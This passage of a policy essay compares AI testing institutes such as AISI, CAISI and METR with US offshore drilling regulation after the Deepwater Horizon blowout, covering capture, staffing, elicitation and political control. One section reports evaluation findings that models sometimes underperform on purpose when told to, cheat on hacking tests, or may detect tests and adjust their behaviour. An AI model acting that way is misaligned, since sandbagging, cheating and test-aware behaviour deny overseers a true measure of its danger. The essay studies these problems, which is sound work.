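At OpenAI's request, METR (2025) made one material edit to its review of the tests OpenAI had run on gpt-oss, but left its conclusions unchanged. The deleted passage compared a published OpenAI paper with an earlier draft, which OpenAI considered confidential, to describe how the company responded to METR's advice to set clearer criteria for dangerous abilities. The edit removed some evidence about how OpenAI handles criticism, but METR told its readers about the deletion.

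METR's work on an Anthropic risk report is easier to check. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* (2026) drew on a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of the report. METR published both the original and updated reviews, with an account of the differences (METR, 2026). Readers can see how METR's assessment changed, but not whether METR softened the original before publishing it.

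These cases show that testers can criticise a developer and keep their access, but not how often testers hold back, since the same criticisms could have been published even if testers had softened many other findings. The criticisms also disrupted the developers' plans fairly little. OpenAI could fix the jailbreak before release, and METR's complaint about time did not stop the company from releasing its models. A harder test of whether critical testers keep their access would be a finding that forced a developer to delay a major release or abandon a model, because the developer would then have much more to gain by choosing a more lenient tester next time.

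Researchers could check whether the institutes soften their findings by comparing their reports with later work by people who test the released models and need nothing from the developers. If these outsiders regularly found serious faults that the institutes had missed or played down, fear of losing access would be one possible explanation. Another is that outsiders may have months to test a model when the institutes had weeks. The institutes' drafts would therefore be better evidence. If a draft described a fault as more serious than the published report did, and the institute had run no new tests in between, a lack of time or skill could not explain the change.

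## Who staffs the AI institutes and who designs their tests

Even with full access to a model, testers need skill to find out what it can do. Developers built up much of that skill because they train the models and are the first to test them. The institutes have gained some of it by hiring people from developers and some through their own work.

### Staff, budgets and pay

AISI had about 200 staff in June 2026, more than 100 of them technical, according to its advert for a new director. CAISI, the US centre, has $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. This implies that AISI has roughly $80 million, or $400,000 per employee, including computing and other purchases. At that rate CAISI could afford about 25 people. ABC News reports that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money. A company that wanted to keep its testers ignorant would be unlikely to ask for this, though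 it might prefer a strong federal centre with no power over it to stricter state laws.

AISI pays lower salaries than the private sector, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. It adds a "technical talent allowance" to the civil service base salary, and a 2025 AISI advert put one research job outside the government's usual pay framework for technical roles. AISI contributes 28.97 per cent of the base salary to employees' pensions, but nothing on the allowance, according to its *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. An employee who received half their pay as allowance would therefore get a contribution worth about 14.5 per cent of their total pay. AISI also offers benefits that a developer can't easily match, such as early access to several companies' models and freedom to do research without having to make a product. But a tester who took the job partly for early access would lose a personal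 benefit if a developer withdrew it.

Developers also hire faster. AI specialists expect to go from application to starting work in about a week, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The UK civil service must normally recruit through fair and open competition, but the law lets the Commission, which regulates recruitment, allow exceptions. After AISI approached it in 2024, the Commission let the institute appoint a small number of specialists under such an exception. It limited the types of role and required technical and behavioural interviews. AISI reported regularly on how it used these approvals, and the Commission later increased the allowance for AISI's department.

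Hiring without open competition may favour people the existing staff know, which is one way a developer's outlook could spread through a public body. The interviews are better at screening out incompetent candidates than at preventing this. The Commission publishes the exceptions it approves, but only for senior posts, so its list probably leaves out most of the technical staff.

### Moves between developers and the institutes

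Irving, in *Why I joined AISI*, describes leading teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he became the institute's chief scientist. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, joined Anthropic after leaving government.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the US centre, then quickly replaced him (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Burns had joined Anthropic in December 2024. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*, the Washington Post reported that the White House removed him after realising he had worked at Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, came from MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, and resigned within months.

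AISI has also hired leaders from outside the developers. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that AISI once gave its top job to an official from GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, who had worked in government since 2007. These few cases suggest that the institutes recruit scientists from developers more than they recruit managers from them.

Several people who built AISI's research have left or stepped back. AISI's careers page lists Irving and Yarin Gal, who was research director, as former staff. Jade Leung gave up her full-time post as chief technology officer at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She remains vice-chair and has a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. If AISI needs equally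 experienced replacements, it may have to recruit from the developers again.

Conflict-of-interest rules cover some of the risks in these moves. CAISI's staff are federal employees, so they are subject to the rule that the Lake Charles inspector broke when he inspected a company he hoped to join. US law also generally bars them from working on matters that affect a company whose shares they own. This is important for staff who come from developers, because developers often pay their employees partly in shares. In Britain, the Business Appointment Rules govern the jobs that officials take after leaving government. On 17 November 2026 the Civil Service Commission published a review, which ministers had requested, recommending ways to modernise the rules for senior officials and political advisers.

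Such rules do little to prevent the cultural capture that Kwak describes, and they cannot remove a conflict that is part of the job. According to AISI's job advert, its director must secure developers' cooperation "while maintaining independence and public trust".

A list of former employers shows which ties exist but not how they affect anyone's decisions. A tester who used to work at OpenAI might go easy on its models, or might know better than anyone where to look for their faults. Tabakovic and Wollmann could look for favouritism in more than a million patent applications, but AISI has tested only a few dozen models. It could still have people grade models' answers with and without the developer's name, then check whether former employees grade their old company's models more generously when they know the name.

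### Why a score depends on know-how

Testers use the term "elicitation" for bringing out a model's full ability. It includes writing prompts that help the model break a task into steps, giving it tools such as a web browser, and having several copies of the model criticise one another's answers. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes the work as "part science, part craft". It also cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as using five to twenty times more computing power during training would have.

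Testers can also fine-tune a model, training it further on the kind of task they want to measure. They need the developer's permission to fine-tune a closed model, but they can practise on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. AISI found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

The table lists what a developer may know about each choice in a test and how an outsider's mistake would usually change the score.

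| Choice | What the developer may know | Usual effect of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Which instructions and formats the model met in training | Score too low |
| Tools | Which tools the model has learned to use | Score too low |
| Fine-tuning | How to retrain the model without damaging its other abilities | Score too low |
| Attempts and computing | How long the model keeps making progress on a hard task | Score too low |
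| Questions | Whether the training data contained them | Score too high |

The number of attempts alone can greatly change a test's result. A model that succeeds at a task 10 per cent of the time will probably fail a single trial, but it has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. A criminal who needs to break into only one network may be able to try many times, so the 65 per cent figure could be the better guide to the danger.

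Most of these mistakes make a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is. A lack of know-how could therefore favour developers even if nobody lobbied and every tester was honest. Testers can allow for this by treating a score as a minimum, much as the regulator in the formal models discounts what the firm says. But they need some know-how to judge how far above the minimum the true figure lies. In 2024, AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* reported that the institute had "a long way to go" before it could claim to draw out nearly as much capability as a determined user could.

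Good elicitation also takes time. AISI's 2024 plan had three levels of testing. Automated tests could finish in a few days but gave little confidence that they had revealed the model's full ability. The most thorough level, which included expert probing and sometimes trials with human volunteers, could take several weeks. The two or three weeks that some developers allow before a release may therefore be too short for it.

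Contaminated questions cause the opposite error, making scores too high. If the questions were in a model's training data, it may reproduce answers that it could not have worked out. The developer can search its training data for the questions, but an outsider usually can't. Testers can write new questions and keep them secret, but when they test a model on the developer's computers, they have to trust the developer not to keep the questions. Scores can also be too high when testers adjust their methods on the same tasks they use for the final score, so AISI keeps separate tasks for each purpose.

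### The same models with more computing

In 2026 AISI found that its own hacking tests had missed much of what models could do because of a routine limit on how many tokens a model could use on each task. A token is a short piece of text, so the limit restricts how much a model can read, write and reason before the test stops. Evaluators had kept these limits fairly low because older models soon got stuck, and a higher limit mostly raised the cost.

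AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that this had changed for models released since November 2025. Working with Irregular, which runs its own hacking evaluations, AISI raised the cap to 50 million tokens. The models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when allowed more than 10 million tokens.

AISI then measured how the cap affects a model's time horizon, defined here as how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. For the most capable models, AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates a horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The low cap reduced the estimate because longer tasks need more tokens, so the test cut off the hardest ones first. A human expert would need about 20 hours to break into one of AISI's practice networks, and no model did it with fewer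 than 30 million tokens.

The cap also changed how fast AI seemed to improve, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60 per cent steeper with the higher cap. AISI had earlier estimated that time horizons doubled every 4.7 months. A trend 60 per cent steeper than that would double them about every 2.9 months, though AISI's two calculations covered different periods.

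The 14-hour estimate is probably less certain than the 2-hour one. In an earlier AISI analysis of this set, the longest task would take a person 12 hours, so the models may not have attempted any task as long as 14 hours.

Differences of this size could change a safety decision. AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5 per cent of tasks with 2 million tokens and might solve 30 per cent with 50 million. In its tests, each doubling of the token limit added about the same number of percentage points, which in this example would be 5.4. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that solves 20 per cent of the tasks. A tester who allowed 10 million tokens would report 17.5 per cent, and the developer could release the model without the safeguards, whereas a tester who allowed 20 million would report about 23 per cent, and the developer would have to add them.

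The episode is evidence that AISI can learn more than developers teach it. AISI discovered the problem using its own private tasks, and raising the cap required a modest amount of money but no secret knowledge. An attempt with the 50-million cap cost about $10 on average, so running 78 tasks ten times each would cost about $7,800. But until AISI raised the cap, its tests understated how dangerous some models were, and a developer training a model for long tasks may have noticed the problem sooner.

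The finding does not apply to every kind of test. *More compute, more capability* reports that on a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget. Extra computing seems to help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), for which AISI researchers and others tested six models on five sets of tasks, warns that tests with low computing limits may miss more of what models can do as models advance.

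Readers can check for this problem only if testers publish their methods. If a report gives the cap and the number of attempts, readers can see whether one company's model had a harder test than another's, and whether a model's score was still rising when the test stopped. Even then, they can't see which techniques the testers didn't think of, or whether they chose a low cap out of habit, to save money or to please the developer. CAISSI had stopped publishing its reports by August 2026, so outsiders can't make even these comparisons for its recent work.

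### Models that recognise a test

Know-how is less useful if the model behaves differently during testing. A model that refuses a dangerous request in a test may be safe, or it may have detected the test, and the refusal alone doesn't show which. The developer holds the training records, which could show whether it rewarded good behaviour in situations that looked like tests. It also holds the logs of its own use, which would show how the model behaves during real work, when there are fewer signs of a test.

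*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that once models detect tests and adjust to them, even full access to weights and training logs does not solve the problem. That seems right if the goal is certainty, but records that narrow down the possible explanations would still help. The paper bases a broader argument about oversight on one person's ratings of six arrangements, including AISI, and Rost acknowledges that the sample can't separate the effect of more capable AI from that of weaker institutions.

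In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could sometimes do badly on purpose when told to, but found no evidence yet of models doing so spontaneously. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating, which can earn models credit they don't deserve, in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. Testers therefore have to examine how a model reached its result as well as whether it succeeded, which takes more staff time than automatic scoring.

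### Who writes the tests and sets the thresholds

Deciding from a test result that a model is too dangerous to release requires a threshold, and governments have mostly left developers to set thresholds themselves. Jackson, Raman and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that the EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier AI expect developers to assess severe risks but leave the methods largely undefined. The EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" methods, but experts don't agree on what those are. Developers have published their own safety frameworks, which set out the model abilities that would call for stronger precautions.

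A tester who measures a model against its developer's own threshold is in a similar position to an MMS inspector who enforced an API standard. The measurement can be strict and independent, but the company has set the limit. An API standard required agreement among companies, whereas each AI developer can choose its own threshold, so a cautious developer need not settle for what the least careful one will accept. AISI began defining its own thresholds in 2024, and the US government sets a classified one for hacking ability.

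Private companies also help governments write test questions. On 28 October 2026 Scale AI, which builds tests and other evaluation tools, released DualChem, the first test from its research partnership with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the test has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale tried the test on about 30 frontier models, which answered about half the questions correctly on average. The best scored about 67 per cent.

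According to Scale's head of policy, the government chose chemistry as the subject and Scale contributed its skill in building tests. He said the government should analyse the results and make the policy decisions. Officials therefore decide what to test but depend on a contractor to build the test. Scale also has a commercial interest in more testing, and said it could build similar tests in any field the government wanted. Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49 per cent of Scale in 2025, so CAISSI's partner is not fully independent of the companies whose models it tests.

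However, the published results were unflattering to developers. Models usually answered questions even when they identified a possible harmful use. A greater weakness of the tests is that correct answers do not measure how much a model helps a novice, because a model could score well by repeating what anyone can find in a textbook. To measure that help, testers need to compare people who use the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search.

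NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has its own testing platform. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that the platform, called AI Technology Evaluation, will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Because NIST controls the data, models should be less likely to have trained on it. NIST will still need people who know which questions reveal a danger.

AISI has moved further towards writing its own tests. According to Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, the institute first adapted public hacking puzzles but found them too simple, unrealistic and a poor guide to how a model would cope with defenders watching for an attack. It therefore built practice networks with different operating systems, realistic layouts and defensive software.

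### Inspect and the vulnerabilities AISI found

Some of the know-how now comes from AISI. It wrote Inspect, a free software framework for testing AI models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States. Daws (2026) reports in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* that AISI also published technical guidance in October 2026 on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate their models.

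Inspect helps a small institute start testing without building its own software or asking a developer for it. Testers still have to choose good prompts and decide when to stop. If most testers use the same framework, they can compare results more easily, but a flaw in it could affect all their results at once.

The strongest evidence of AISI's skill is the faults it has found. Its parent department, DSIT (2026), says AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in March that AISI had found a large number of vulnerabilities in developers' models. Both claims come from the government, which runs AISI, and the number of vulnerabilities is weak evidence of how serious they were.

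Testers rely less on the developer's judgement when they look for ways past a model's safeguards than when they measure its abilities. If a request makes the model give a forbidden answer, the tester can show that answer to the developer, and neither side has to argue about how hard the tester should have tried. AISI could hardly have found so many faults if it had known only what developers told it.

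But such findings do a developer little harm, since it can fix the faults before release. These findings are therefore much better evidence of AISI's skill than of its willingness to report that a model is too dangerous to release.

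## What changed offshore after 2010, and what the changes test

In *Captured by Disaster?* (2014), the political scientist Carrigan grants that the MMS looked at first like perhaps the clearest case of regulatory capture in recent US history, but he thinks it mostly gave elected politicians what they wanted, which was more oil and more revenue. If he is right, better engineers would have made little difference, because the MMS would have favoured drilling even if it had known as much as BP. The reforms after the blowout offer a partial test of his view, because some changed the agency's mission, some changed what its staff knew, and others changed what it could require of companies.

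### An agency that followed its instructions

In *Structured to Fail?*, the 2012 dissertation that preceded his 2017 book, Carrigan describes how Washington's priorities changed in the mid-1990s. In 1995 Congress waived royalties on many new deepwater leases. The average water depth at the Gulf's producing oil wells had grown by less than four feet a month over the previous five years, and it grew by almost 18 feet a month over the next five. In 2006 another law gave the MMS a year to offer 8.3 million acres of the Gulf for lease, most of which had been off limits.

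Between 1983 and 1996, the Minerals Management Service's funding for safety regulation fell by about 2 per cent a year after inflation, compared with almost 6 per cent for leasing and about 7 per cent for the search for new oil fields. From 1996 to 2009 all three budgets grew, but the budget for regulation grew the least.

Congress also largely stopped asking about safety. In *Reform in Real Time*, Carrigan counts 22 hearings with MMS witnesses that dealt substantially with regulation between 1982 and 1995, but only one, mainly about drilling on land, between 1996 and 2009. The public seems to have agreed with these priorities. In a 2001 Gallup poll, respondents favored the environment over energy production by 16 percentage points, but by March 2010 they favored energy production by seven.

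Carrigan also has an innocent explanation for the agency's closeness to the largest oil companies. The number of companies producing in the Gulf doubled between 1985 and 1992, as small firms bought ageing fields. The MMS worried that the small firms lacked money and experience, so it concentrated its inspections on them, while working with the large companies on deepwater technology that neither side yet understood. A public-spirited regulator with too few staff might well trust the companies with the best records. But a 1998 study for the MMS found no evidence that the small firms performed worse, and the Macondo well belonged to one of the largest companies.

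Political pressure does not rule out industry influence, because the industry also lobbied the politicians. Moss and Carpenter read Carrigan's work as showing that special interests did influence the MMS, but that voters and legislators pushed it in the same direction. The agency's decisions therefore cannot show which mattered more. *Why Agencies Fail*, a blog post on a Middlebury College site, also says that the MMS did what Gulf members of Congress expected. It relies partly on an interview with Chris Oynes, who had run the agency's Gulf office and had an obvious reason to spread the blame.

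Politicians may also have wanted more drilling because they knew no more about its dangers than the MMS did. Less than three weeks before the blowout, President Obama said that oil rigs "generally don't cause spills". The record seemed to support him, since offshore operations had spilled about 121,000 barrels in the 35 years to 2009. Macondo would spill about 40 times as much in three months. A regulator that understood deepwater wells better might have persuaded Congress that the earlier record was a poor guide, so the gap in expertise could have influenced the instructions the MMS received.

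Carrigan's account also explains some of the agency's mistakes better than others. A political wish for more oil can explain a small staff and quick approvals. It explains less well why the official let BP set its cement plug at 3,000 feet, since no law required him to accept an argument he lacked the training to judge.

### Splitting the agency

The Obama administration blamed the agency's mixture of duties. By October 2011 the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) handled leasing, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) regulated safety, and a third office collected revenue. The split changed each body's mission but did not itself give anyone more knowledge or powers.

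Some statistical evidence supports the idea that mixed duties do harm. Carrigan's 2017 book used White House performance scores for 1,062 programmes at 144 federal agencies, according to a review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Regulators with other duties scored 32 per cent lower on average than regulators without them. Employees of the regulators with other duties were also less likely to know how their work contributed to the agency's goals, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. But the White House was grading its own administration, and the scores measured how well programmes performed, not how strict they were. Governments may also combine duties when the work is complicated and needs close coordination, so the difficulty of the work could explain some of the low scores.

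At the MMS, the conflict between revenue and safety was probably weaker than the reformers believed. If the agency had neglected safety to bring in money, it should have been good at collecting it. But the revenue staff worked mainly in Colorado and the offshore staff mainly near the Gulf, and they shared so little information that revenue collection suffered. Between 1986 and 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published 34 reports on the agency's revenue work and only seven on its offshore management.

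Leasing and safety were much more closely connected, and they remained so after the split. Carrigan cites a GAO audit from July 2012, which found that the two new bureaus still shared a computer system and an office in New Orleans. Officials had identified 49 points at which the bureaus depended on each other and had arranged for them to keep cooperating. One official said staff could still "walk down the hall" to settle problems with colleagues in the other bureau. But the audit came only nine months after the split, so it could not show whether this cooperation lasted.

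The split did give safety a more prominent place at the top of the department. Walter Cruickshank, who worked for US offshore regulators for more than 40 years, told Northey and Stevenson (2026, *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*) that a safety official now attended the regular meetings between bureau heads and political leaders. Before the split, those leaders had mostly discussed offshore safety after something went wrong. An official at these meetings can tell political leaders what engineers know, even if the engineers know no more than before.

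Public attention faded quickly. In Gallup's May 2010 poll, people who put the environment ahead of energy were back in the lead, by 16 points, but by the following March those who put energy first led by nine. Carrigan suggests that a largely symbolic split of the agency had the advantage of meeting the demand for action without committing the government to a policy the public would soon stop wanting. That argument assumes that the public's calmer view was the better one, which is doubtful for a danger that most people hear about only after a disaster.

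### Rules, money and expertise

Other reforms dealt more directly with the regulator's lack of expertise. Congress approved $29 million in emergency funds, and the administration then asked for another $91 million for 2011, to come partly from higher inspection fees. The safety bureau set up formal training for inspectors, and Congress later let the Interior Department pay some offshore engineers and geologists up to 25 per cent above the normal minimum rates. In 2013 the department announced an Ocean Energy Safety Institute at Texas A&M University to give the government independent advice and train its staff in new technology.

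If officials had been lenient because they lacked knowledge, these measures should have made them stricter even under the same politicians. But new rules and the memory of a recent disaster could also have made them stricter. An engineer who questioned a well design in 2011 may have done so because they knew more about wells, had a new rule to cite, or feared approving a well that would fail as Macondo had.

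The new drilling rules mainly increased the regulator's powers, and the regulator still took much of its expertise from outside. The October 2010 rule required professional engineers and independent experts to check companies' well designs and control equipment. Its final version, in 2012, made another API recommended practice compulsory, on sealing off layers of rock from which oil or gas might flow.

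The government also used its control over permits to make companies prepare for a blowout. It suspended deepwater drilling in May 2010 and lifted the suspension that October, but approved no new deepwater well until the following February. ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell set up a company to build equipment for containing a spill, partly to persuade the government to let drilling resume. The first permit went to Noble Energy, which could use a capping system that another group of companies had designed. The government would still depend on companies' ships, equipment and engineers to close a well.

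Safety management followed a similar pattern. The 2010 rule made the API's text binding, and a 2013 addition gave any worker the authority to stop dangerous work and required independent, accredited auditors to check each company's system. In March 2011 the API announced the Center for Offshore Safety, which would help companies set up the required systems and certify the auditors. The National Commission had wanted a safety institute separate from the API, but the industry put the Center inside it. The API therefore wrote the standard and housed the body that certified the auditors. Certification can show that auditors are competent, but in Gujarat competent auditors still gave false reports when the plants chose and paid them.

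In 2016 BSEE issued a broader rule on well control, with stricter requirements for blowout preventers and for monitoring wells from shore. It too drew on API standards. The Trump administration relaxed parts of the rule in 2019, and the Biden administration tightened some of them again in 2023. The bureau's expertise is unlikely to have fallen and then risen over the same years, so changes of president explain these reversals much better. This supports Carrigan's view that politicians set the agency's priorities.

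| Reform | What it mainly changed | Main source of expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue, 2010–11 | Mission | The existing officials |
| More money, training and higher pay | Knowledge and capacity | Government staff |
| Drilling safety rule, 2010 and 2012 | Powers | Outside engineers and API standards |
| Compulsory safety management, 2010 and 2013 | Powers | Companies, an API text and accredited auditors |
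| Center for Offshore Safety, 2011 | The industry's own organisation | Companies and the API |
| Ocean Energy Safety Institute, 2013 | Knowledge | A university |
| Well-control rule, 2016, and its revisions | Powers | Bureau engineers and API standards |

### The merger and staff cuts of 2026

On 10 July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum merged BOEM and BSEE into the Marine Minerals Administration. Revenue collection stayed separate, and existing safety rules, including those that rely on API standards, remained in force. The Interior Department's order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, explains that the two bureaus had needed separate leaders, computer systems and support staff. The new director has a year to report on improvements to safety and inspection.

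In the order, the department also argues that reviews of the disaster mainly blamed companies' operational failures rather than the MMS's structure. That is true of the immediate causes, but the National Commission also concluded that combining leasing with safety had confused the agency's goals and made it "more susceptible to outside pressures". Two days before Burgum signed the order, leading Democrats requested an investigation into whether the merger would weaken oversight, as Northey and Stevenson reported in *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026).

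James Noe, a lawyer who lobbies for the offshore industry, told Northey and Stevenson that oil companies had not pushed for the merger. He has an interest in saying so, but officials had discussed the idea since 2011, and the Interior Secretary had considered it in 2017. The split had changed little in the staff's daily work, so undoing it may not change much either. Cruickshank thought safety could stay prominent in the merged agency if its leaders wanted that.

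The loss of staff may matter more. The two bureaus employed about 1,500 people under the Biden administration but only about 1,000 by April 2026, and the Trump administration proposed cutting that to 874. Hundreds had taken buyouts or early retirement, which probably cost the bureaus some of their most experienced people. Cruickshank noted that more lease sales would create more work only if companies decided to drill, and that employees who had worked on offshore wind could move to oil and gas. But someone who has reviewed wind farms cannot immediately take over from an engineer who reviews deepwater wells.

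In Alaska, the top offshore safety official warned in a public comment that staffing had fallen below a sustainable level. The administration put him on leave after the comment made the news. His case suggests that expertise has little effect when political leaders do not want to hear it.

Political priorities have changed alongside the cuts, so the cuts don't provide a clean reverse test of the 2010 reforms, in which fewer experts would enforce the same rules. A 2025 law requires many more lease sales, and in August 2026 the Interior Department proposed easing safety requirements for Arctic drilling, the second such attempt under Trump, as Anchondo reports in *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements* (2026). If inspections become more lenient, researchers will again struggle to tell whether officials knew less or were following their leaders.

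### What accident and inspection figures can show

US waters have had no blowout on the scale of Macondo since 2010, but that is weak evidence that the reforms worked. There was one such disaster in the 28 years the MMS existed. If these disasters happen at random, once every 28 years on average, and the reforms made no difference, the chance of having none in the next 16 years would still be about 56 per cent. If the reforms had halved the risk, the chance would be about 75 per cent, which is too close to 56 for 16 years without a disaster to show which is true. At the old rate, the chance of having no disaster would fall to 5 per cent only over a period of about 84 years.

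Smaller accidents are more common, so their numbers can reveal a change sooner. But spill volumes were low for years before Macondo, and workers' injury rates mostly reflect other hazards. Near misses, such as losses of well control, would be a better guide, though a stricter reporting rule can make them seem more common even as drilling becomes safer.

Inspection counts are also hard to interpret. The Interior Department reports about 11,980 inspections of oil and gas structures in 2025. That is roughly nine for each of the nearly 1,300 structures offshore. The total does not show whether inspectors understood the equipment or relied on the company's staff to explain it.

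GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas*, dated 5 November 2026, gives more useful detail about BSEE's work on preparing for oil spills. The rules for companies' spill plans date from 1997. BSEE began trying to update them soon after it was created in 2011, but in May 2026 a proposed rule that included lessons from the Deepwater Horizon was stalled within the Interior Department. The bureau evidently knew what it wanted to change, so a lack of expertise is a poor explanation for the delay.

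BSEE also tests companies' readiness with spill exercises. It met its annual target for the most valuable unannounced exercises only once in seven years, and its oversight activities had declined since 2019. Officials told GAO that they had fewer plans to oversee, different priorities and fewer staff. Exercises take place only if the bureau organises them, so a staff shortage means companies are tested less often, whereas with permits it would make them wait.

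### Norway and the United Kingdom

Carrigan notes that the United States was following Norway and Britain when it separated leasing from safety. After the Piper Alpha disaster, Britain moved offshore safety from its energy department to the Health and Safety Executive, which had no role in promoting oil production. Norway created a separate safety authority in 2004. The 2026 merger therefore moved the United States away from a model it had adopted only 15 years earlier.

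Both countries also make the company responsible for showing that its plan is safe. In Britain, the operator submits a safety case, a document in which it identifies what could cause a major accident on an installation and argues that it has reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The installation cannot operate until the regulator accepts the case. Norway relies less on a single document, but its regulator can also withhold consent. Orth (2012), in *Administering America's Offshore Oil Fields*, argues that the United States would get better results from fewer, performance-based rules.

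A regulator with fewer rules does not necessarily need fewer experts. An MMS official could tell from the permit application alone whether a cement plug was within 1,000 feet of the sea floor. Without such a limit, an official has to judge whether the proposed depth is safe for the particular well, and notice any danger the company has left out of the application.

Officials needed similar expertise to judge requests for exceptions to the MMS's own rules. A full safety case would have given the official who approved BP's deeper plug more to read than BP's short request did, but he would still have needed the knowledge to challenge it.

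Britain's regulator employs specialist inspectors, typically engineers with professional qualifications and industry experience. Like the MMS, it therefore recruits from the same pool of people as the oil companies. Britain and Norway both charge companies for much of their regulators' work, which helps pay for specialists without relying entirely on the general budget. But Britain's regulator still has to compete with oil companies for staff, and because its inspectors are civil servants, government pay rules limit what it can offer them.

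The US safety-management rule requires less of officials than the British system does. A company must have a plan and arrange for audits, but the regulator does not have to accept the plan before the company drills. The United States could therefore introduce the rule within months of the blowout, without first hiring the engineers needed to challenge every company's plan.

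## Political control and new laws in AI oversight

In 2026 the White House took closer control of CAISSI, the US centre that tests AI models. That year, legislators in Britain and the United States proposed or passed laws meant to make testing depend less on developers' goodwill. Carrigan thinks the MMS mostly did what elected politicians wanted, and events at CAISSI raise the possibility that AI overseers will do the same.

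### CAISSI in 2026

Collin Burns started as the centre's director on Monday 20 April, and by Thursday the White House had reportedly pushed him out because he had worked at Anthropic. The company had been fighting bitterly with the administration, according to a Washington Post account relayed in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). A Commerce Department official said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction.

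His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science late in Trump's first term, as MeriTalk reports, and left after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on 20 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), but gave CyberScoop no details. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, according to The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*. In November the centre still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in.

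The centre also stopped publishing its findings, only weeks after it gained access to more companies' models. By early May it had completed more than 40 model assessments and had just reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

Who ordered the halt is less certain. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), an unsigned web page, names the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, among the officials responsible. It links the order to President Trump's decision on 2 June to set up classified tests. Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter, dated 26 June, with questions for Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology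 policy, about reports of the halt. Members of Congress asked more questions in August.

Cairncross and Kratsios already had a role at the centre. In October Reuters, citing The Information, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage it about six months earlier. Three of the centre's senior officials were to move to the White House and report to them. In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

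Some critics fear that the White House will politicise the centre's decisions, or that officials will alter or tone down its findings to please the technology industry. Others told the Associated Press that working closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps add to its small budget of $10 million a year. Cruickshank thought offshore safety had gained attention in a similar way after the government split up the MMS. But the drawbacks of the new arrangement are easier to see than the benefits, because a finding that changed a decision inside the White House might never become public.

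### Political orders and dependence on developers

Fear of losing access to models does not explain these events well. Testers with that fear would probably soften or delay unfavourable findings, but the halt covered all the centre's reports, including any favourable to a developer, and it came when more developers were agreeing to cooperate.

Burns's removal also runs against what cultural capture predicts. The bank regulators Kwak describes trusted industry people too readily, whereas the White House reportedly distrusted Burns because of a former employer. This distrust may have been a reasonable concern about a conflict of interest, or part of the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. Either way, the centre lost a director who had worked inside two of the companies it tests.

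Political orders are the better explanation, though much of the evidence comes from unnamed officials. This doesn't rule out industry influence, because companies can also influence the politicians who give the orders. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Trump made the announcement after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* points out that the participating companies know the details of the government's voluntary review scheme but the public does not. This secrecy may protect national security, but it also spares developers bad publicity. Nobody has shown that developers asked for the halt, and OpenAI was calling for more support for the centre. Moss and Carpenter argue that politicians and industry pushed the MMS in the same direction, and that could also be true here.

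Politicians can also make regulators dependent on industry expertise. In September Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and by early November his administration had not said how it would monitor them. A government that decides to accept companies' claims without checking them has little use for experts who could contradict them, and may not pay for many. Better-trained testers would not solve that problem, because their superiors could still keep the test results secret.

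### Statutory access in Britain

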